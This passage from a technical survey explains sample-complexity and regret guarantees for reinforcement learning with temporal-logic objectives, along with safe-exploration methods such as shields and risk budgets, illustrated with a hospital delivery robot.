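Perez and colleagues find a policy with an algorithm called ω-PAC. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led straight to success. The best policy in this optimistic model is either close to the best in reality or likely to lead the robot to a state and action that it has tried fewer than k times. The algorithm stops once it has tried every action k times in every state that the policy can reach within T steps. The final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic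 factors, the sample bound is proportional to |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

In one test, Perez and colleagues had a robot patrol between two cells of a small grid with a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. According to their formula for k, the robot has to try each action about 71 million times in each state, and this only guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, so they suspect that k is larger than necessary.

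They also show how to derive a limit on T from p_min, but the result can be extremely loose. The smallest transition probability in this grid is 0.2, so their formula gives a limit of about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

### Discounting the formula

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the objective. Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL gives every temporal operator a random expiry time. For example, F₀.₁ goal has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, and the robot must reach the goal before it does. This makes a PAC guarantee possible, but the guarantee doesn't help anyone choose between the buttons in the mirror environments if p is one in a million. Even the best policy then succeeds only about once in 100,000 runs, so both buttons are ε-optimal for any reasonable ε.

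In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that an objective has a PAC guarantee if it is uniformly continuous. An objective here is a function that gives each infinite run a score, and it is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For instance, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, two runs that agree for 66 steps have discounted returns within 0.01 of each other. A learner can therefore ignore everything after step H and solve a problem with a fixed horizon. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the guarantee limits the learner's computation as well as the number of samples it needs.

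An LTL formula takes only the values 0 and 1, so it is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary. Yang and colleagues found that reward machines with discounting, geometric LTL and Bozkurt's objective with two discount factors all meet their condition.

Discounting only when a reward arrives ranks policies correctly but does not meet this condition. Two runs can share the same first H steps without earning a reward, after which one earns rewards forever and the other never earns any, so their returns are far apart. In the mirror environments, this objective ranks policies exactly as F goal does, so it can't have a PAC guarantee. The same argument applies to the undiscounted reward by Hahn and colleagues. The argument therefore contradicts a conjecture in the 2021 paper that such approximations of LTL have PAC guarantees whenever their parameters are fixed.

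With Bozkurt's objective, the same problem appears in the choice of γ. If p is one in a million and γ is 0.9999, always pressing the correct button has a value of only about 0.01, and always pressing the wrong one has a value of 0. A guarantee with ε = 0.05 therefore allows either button. To separate their values clearly, the designer would need 1 − γ to be no larger than about p, but p is unknown.

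### Counting the regret

Majumdar and colleagues measure the performance of all the policies used during learning, as well as the final one. If v* is the best possible satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

They call an algorithm regret-free if the average, R(K)/K, tends to 0.

The algorithm needs a known p_min to learn the environment's graph. The graph, together with an automaton for the formula, shows which groups of states the robot should reach and which it should avoid. In each episode, the robot follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment that fits the data. It stops at a good group or at a deadline, and returns to the start if it enters a bad group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret grows roughly in proportion to √K.

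Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may use suboptimal policies infinitely often. For example, if the best policy always succeeds, a learner could use a policy that always fails in place of the best one in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 episodes, its total regret would be 100, an average of only 0.01 per episode.

Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a designer can stop training once their bound on the average regret is small enough. This would take a very long time even for a small problem. With five states, three actions, δ = 0.1 and episodes of up to 100 steps, the largest term of the bound on total regret exceeds the number of episodes, K, until K is about 100 million. Total regret can never exceed K, so the bound provides no information before then. The algorithm may do much better than the bound suggests. In grid-world tests with goals to reach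 and areas to avoid, it converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

### Average rewards

Maximising the average reward per step over the whole run can favour the wrong policy, just as maximising a discounted return can. This is true even for a patrol, which has no natural end and so might seem better suited to an average. In the discounting example, the fast route averages 0.9 and the slow route 0.1, so maximising the average still selects the fast route, even though it sometimes fails.

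Alur and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that no single reward machine that reads only labels can express G F b through average rewards in every environment. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do so.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) shows that average rewards can express LTL objectives if a reward machine assigns them. A reward machine that reads states and actions could, for instance, also reward the robot at every step of the slow route. The paper also proves that rewards without memory are not enough in general, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. To learn from the average rewards, its method solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. Palasamudram and colleagues credit the paper with the first proof of convergence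 to the optimal value for LTL, but note that it does not implement the method.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) restricts both the environment and the formula. In the basic version of the method, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, an assumption Hasanbeig and colleagues call ergodicity. The formula φ must be equivalent to F φ, so that a bad start never matters. The patrol G F A ∧ G F B meets this condition. In such an environment, the robot can always recover from a mistake, so there can't be a fast route that sometimes fails forever.

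Kazemi and colleagues' agent learns in a single endless run without resets. An automaton with states it cannot leave can interfere with this, so they construct a reward machine that always allows the agent to return. They prove that learning converges, and report that their method reliably found optimal policies in tests without resets, including some where earlier methods failed. Like LCRL's guarantee, theirs holds only in the limit and does not specify how many samples are needed.

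The method can also maximise a second average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. In the hospital, the designer would have to handle the corridor through this second reward. The rule G ¬unsafe is not equivalent to F G ¬unsafe, because one early visit to the corridor violates only the first. The designer could instead penalise each visit in the second reward, so that the robot learns to take the long way.

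## What can be guaranteed while learning is under way?

The guarantees in the previous section mostly concern the robot's final policy. A hospital that trains its robot on the wards also needs to know what the robot may do while it is learning. Papers that call a method "safe during learning" can mean three different things. The strongest guarantee is that no violation ever happens. A weaker one bounds the chance of a violation in each step or episode. The weakest is only that the agent has fewer violations than some comparison agent, usually in an experiment.

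A shielded agent can violate safety constraints while learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes shields for small grid worlds and masks the blocked actions, so that "unsafe actions are never executed". Its shielded agents still had a small number of violations while learning to avoid slipping into lava. This is possible because the shield blocks only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, and a permitted action can lead to a violation.

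### Why an agent needs to know something first

Suppose the robot starts in the hall with three actions and no information about where they lead. Any learning method gives at least one of these actions a probability of 1/3 or more at the first step. In some possible hospital, that action leads straight down the stairs and the other two are harmless. The robot can't yet tell which hospital it is in, so it takes that action there with the same probability. Every learning method therefore has some environment where it breaks the rule at the first step with probability at least 1/3, even though a robot that knew the building would never break it.

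By the same argument, an agent with k actions cannot guarantee a chance of violation below 1/k, let alone zero. The argument also applies later in training, whenever the agent tries an action it has learned nothing about.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, discuss the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions has an unboundedly good reward, the other has an unboundedly bad one, and an agent can only guess which is which. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that an agent can't completely avoid harm without some external or prior knowledge. Requiring the best possible policy makes harm even harder to avoid. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) finds that an agent that must eventually become optimal in every environment has to keep exploring, including where exploration can destroy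 it, and calls this a "fundamental negative result" for safe exploration.

The argument doesn't cover rules about the agent's own actions. If a robot's motor tends to fail after two right turns in a row, a supervisor can forbid the second turn without any information about the building. Chen proves that such a supervisor exists and builds it as an automaton that reads only the actions taken so far. This rule protects the motor but doesn't prevent the robot from driving down the stairs.

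### What can replace trial and error

A designer who knows every possible outcome of each action can rule out violations, provided that the robot starts where a safe course exists. If the designer also knows the probabilities of those outcomes, a shield can allow a limited risk of violation. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how the guarantee weakens as the designer knows less.

The agent learns two policies, one for the task and a backup that only tries to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, a shield evaluates the risk of taking it and then following the backup. If that risk is below the limit for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action. If the probabilities are known, the shield can calculate these risks before the first episode.

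Without them, one version of RECREG estimates the probabilities by counting. Its guarantee applies once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

(H/ε)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where H is a number of steps within which any excessive risk must show, ε the tolerated error in the risk, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For the hospital's five places and three actions, with H = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 29 million tries per action, leaving aside an unspecified constant. Those tries include the short way, so the robot would enter the corridor almost three million times before the guarantee began. Another version learns the risks directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only in the limit.

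Data from old logs or a simulator can spare the robot these tries. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to compute an interval for each transition probability, and its shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. Suppose 20 recorded trips by the short way all went well, which happens about one time in eight. A shield based on the observed frequency would use a risk of 0, while the robust shield would use 16.8%, the upper end of the 95% interval. After 1,000 trips with 100 corridor entries, the interval runs from 8.2% to 12.0%, so an episode limit of 15% would then allow one trip.

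In experiments with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state, shields based on observed frequencies often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. Interval-based shields stayed within the limit, but sometimes couldn't be computed when there were too few samples. Each satisfaction rate is a coarse estimate because it comes from only 45 test episodes, 15 in each of three runs. A shield with a 5% violation rate would show no violations in that many episodes about one time in ten. The intervals also can't exclude an outcome that never occurred in the data, so the designer must know the environment's graph or a minimum transition probability.

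The robot can obey the rule forever by always using a known safe fallback, such as waiting in the hall, but it then learns nothing about the other actions. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent repeatedly chooses between abstaining, which always earns 0, and following a policy that works in familiar situations. They prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to 0.

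Smoothness lets an agent draw conclusions about situations it hasn't tried. Suppose the robot stops one metre short of the stairs on level ground, and each degree of slope lengthens its braking distance by at most 0.2 metres. It can then safely try any slope below five degrees. Liaw and Plaut make a similar assumption about rewards, but their algorithm allows limited losses while it explores, so it guarantees low average regret rather than no violations.

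A robot that can see nearby labels knows where the nearby hazards are, but not whether an action might take it into one. If it also knows that a move can carry it at most one cell and that standing still is reliable, it can move freely until it is next to a hazard. It must then stop for good, unless it knows more about its moves.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that most physical systems would break before they had explored enough. Their method keeps the agent able to return from wherever it explores. Finding the best exploration policy among those guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard, so the method searches only some of them and may miss the best one.

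Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead train a critic to deliberately overestimate danger and prove a bound on the chance of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. Such a bound can't be small from the outset in every environment, by the argument about the first step, so its usefulness depends on what the critic has already learned.

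| Method | Promise during learning | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a safety game | no violations | every possible outcome of each action |
| Chen's supervisor | no violations of rules about the agent's own actions | none about the environment |
| Risk-budget shield and RECREG with a known model | bounded chance per episode | all probabilities that affect safety |
| Interval-based shield | bounded chance per episode, if the intervals are right | samples of every action, and the graph or a minimum probability |
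| RECREG with counted probabilities | bounded chance after enough tries | a limit on how long a danger can stay hidden |
| Conservative safety critic | bounded chance per training iteration | a critic that doesn't underestimate danger |
| Signal temporal logic controller | visits on time or with bounded delay | a motion model, speed limits and a feasible starting point |
| Cautious agent (2020) | fewer violations | nearby labels and a belief about its own moves |
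| Learned penalties | at best fewer violations | a cost signal |

### How small risks accumulate

Even when the chance of a violation in each episode is bounded, at least one violation during training can be almost certain. If each episode independently has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 500 episodes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

| Risk per episode | Expected violations in 500 episodes | Chance of at least one |
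|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.002% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

To keep the total risk at 1%, the designer therefore has to limit the chance of a violation in each episode to 1 in 50,000. Testing can hardly confirm a rate that low, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 episodes without a violation, 300 times as many as the training itself.

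A per-step threshold doesn't take earlier risks into account. If it permits the short way on the first trip, it also permits it on the five-hundredth. A budget for all of training shrinks with each risk the robot takes, so it eventually rules out the short way. The budgets in RECREG and in the risk-budget shield reset each episode, so they limit the risk of a single episode but not the total risk over training.

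A designer who wants a budget for all of training must also decide how to spread it. Equal shares are simple, but Goodall and Belardinelli find that equal shares for the steps of an episode are typically too cautious. For runs without an end, they suggest giving step t the share

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

because these shares add up to ε. If a designer used this formula for episodes instead of steps, the first episode would get 61% of the budget and the first ten 94%. The robot could then take the largest risks when it knew least, so a schedule that saves most of the budget for later would make more sense.

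The budget also has to cover the backup policy's risk, which the theorem in RECREG leaves out. It requires only that the backup's risk at the start is below ε and that the step limits add up to at most ε. Suppose ε is 10% and an episode has ten steps with a limit of 1% each. The robot starts on a wet ramp where every action has a 9% risk, so the backup takes the first step. If the robot reaches dry ground, where waiting is safe, the task policy can take a 0.99% risk at each of the other nine steps. The total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.9901⁹, or about 16.8%. Subtracting the backup's initial risk from the budget and dividing only the remainder among the steps solves the problem.

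In tests on small environments, RECREG stayed close to its safety limits in almost all cases. But the main figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they are little evidence of how it performed in the early episodes, when the versions without a known model are least reliable.

### Deadlines and counts

G F B and recurrence fairness between the wards are liveness properties, so no finite amount of training can violate them. A guarantee that such a formula won't be violated during training therefore places no constraint on what the robot does.

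A deadline makes the requirement one that the robot can violate. Goodall and Belardinelli use one in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The hospital could require a visit to ward B in every 200 steps. For social fairness, the requirement can be a limit on a running count, such as a difference of at most three visits between the wards. Cano and colleagues point out that regulators usually assess fairness after a bounded time or at regular intervals, so such a limit may also be closer to what an organisation has to demonstrate.

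The clock and the counters must keep running between episodes. If episodes last 100 steps and the clock restarts each time, a 200-step deadline never expires, and the robot can ignore ward B throughout training. The problem is milder when the deadline is shorter than the episode. In the charger task of Yüksel and colleagues, which has 90-step windows and 300-step episodes, the robot can visit a charger at step 210, finish the episode without another visit, and wait until step 90 of the next one. If the battery carried over, it would have to last 180 steps, twice the length of the window.

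### When the robot can't be both safe and on time

Suppose building work has lengthened the long way to ward B to 12 steps, but the ward needs each delivery within 10. The short way still ends in the corridor one time in ten, after which the robot can return to the hall and try again in time. The hospital allows the robot to enter the corridor in at most 1% of requests. The robot can meet the deadline only by taking the short way, but it can stay within the safety limit only by taking the short way for at most one request in ten.

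| Choice | Requests with a corridor entry, per 1,000 | Late deliveries, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| keep the safety limit | 10 | 900 |
| relax the limit to 5% | 50 | 500 |
| keep the deadline | 100 | almost none |

More training can't remove this conflict. Avoiding one corridor entry makes ten deliveries late, and we can't tell from the formulas or the training data whether that is a good trade. It may be acceptable if the deliveries are clean linen but not if they are emergency medicine.

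If nobody ranks the two requirements, the software does so by default. A safety game that includes both has no winning strategy once a request arrives. When no action is within its risk limit, Mitta and colleagues' agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so here it goes the long way and delivers late. Yüksel and colleagues avoid some conflicts by starting episodes only where the robot can meet every deadline. If the robot later falls behind, a weight in their controller sets the trade-off between lateness and larger corrections to the learner's actions.

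The designer can calculate the table, but the people responsible for both kinds of harm should choose the row. In a hospital, these are its managers and clinical staff. They need to choose before training starts, because otherwise the robot will learn whichever ranking is in the default settings.

### Wrong labels, hidden states and learned models

A shield can't detect when its labels are wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses such errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single guess with a set of candidates. The set contains the truth with a chosen probability. For a robot's location, for example, the set might include both the corridor and the lobby.

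A 95% perception guarantee doesn't make the robot 95% safe. The set could miss the true place in five of 100 readings, and all five could be next to the stairs. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one over 100 steps is 99.4%. The paper proves a safety guarantee for shields in general, as long as the agent never reaches a state with no allowed action, but leaves the corresponding guarantee for the conformal shield to future work.

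Partial observation is a different problem, because the sensors may be accurate but not show everything that matters. Suppose the passage and the wet landing look the same to the robot. Going back is safe in the passage, but on the landing every action may lead to the ramp. A robot that starts in the hall and remembers its moves can tell that it is in the passage. If someone switches the robot on in one of the two places instead, without telling it which, it has no action that is safe in both.

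A shield can track every place where the robot might be and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. This requires knowing where each action can lead, and Goodall and Belardinelli note that safety under partial observation can be guaranteed if this is known. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) covers partially observed environments whose models have probability intervals instead of exact probabilities.

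Neural networks leave another gap in the guarantee, even with correct labels and full observation. The proof for RECREG with estimated probabilities requires the learned model to be accurate for every state and action. With an error allowance of 1% and a look-ahead of 30 steps, the estimated probabilities for each action may differ from the true ones by at most 0.033% in total. Enough visits can ensure this with high probability when the model is a table, but a game seen as images has too many states to list and check.

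Goodall and Belardinelli also built a neural version, which simulates future steps with a learned model and estimates the risk from those runs. They claim safety only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the real ones. In *Seaquest*, this version averaged a higher score than the other methods tested and a low violation rate over five training runs. An unconstrained agent also rarely broke one of the two rules, which covers oxygen, enemies and when to surface, because obeying it is mostly good play. The other rule, a 30-step deadline, is therefore the better test of the shield.
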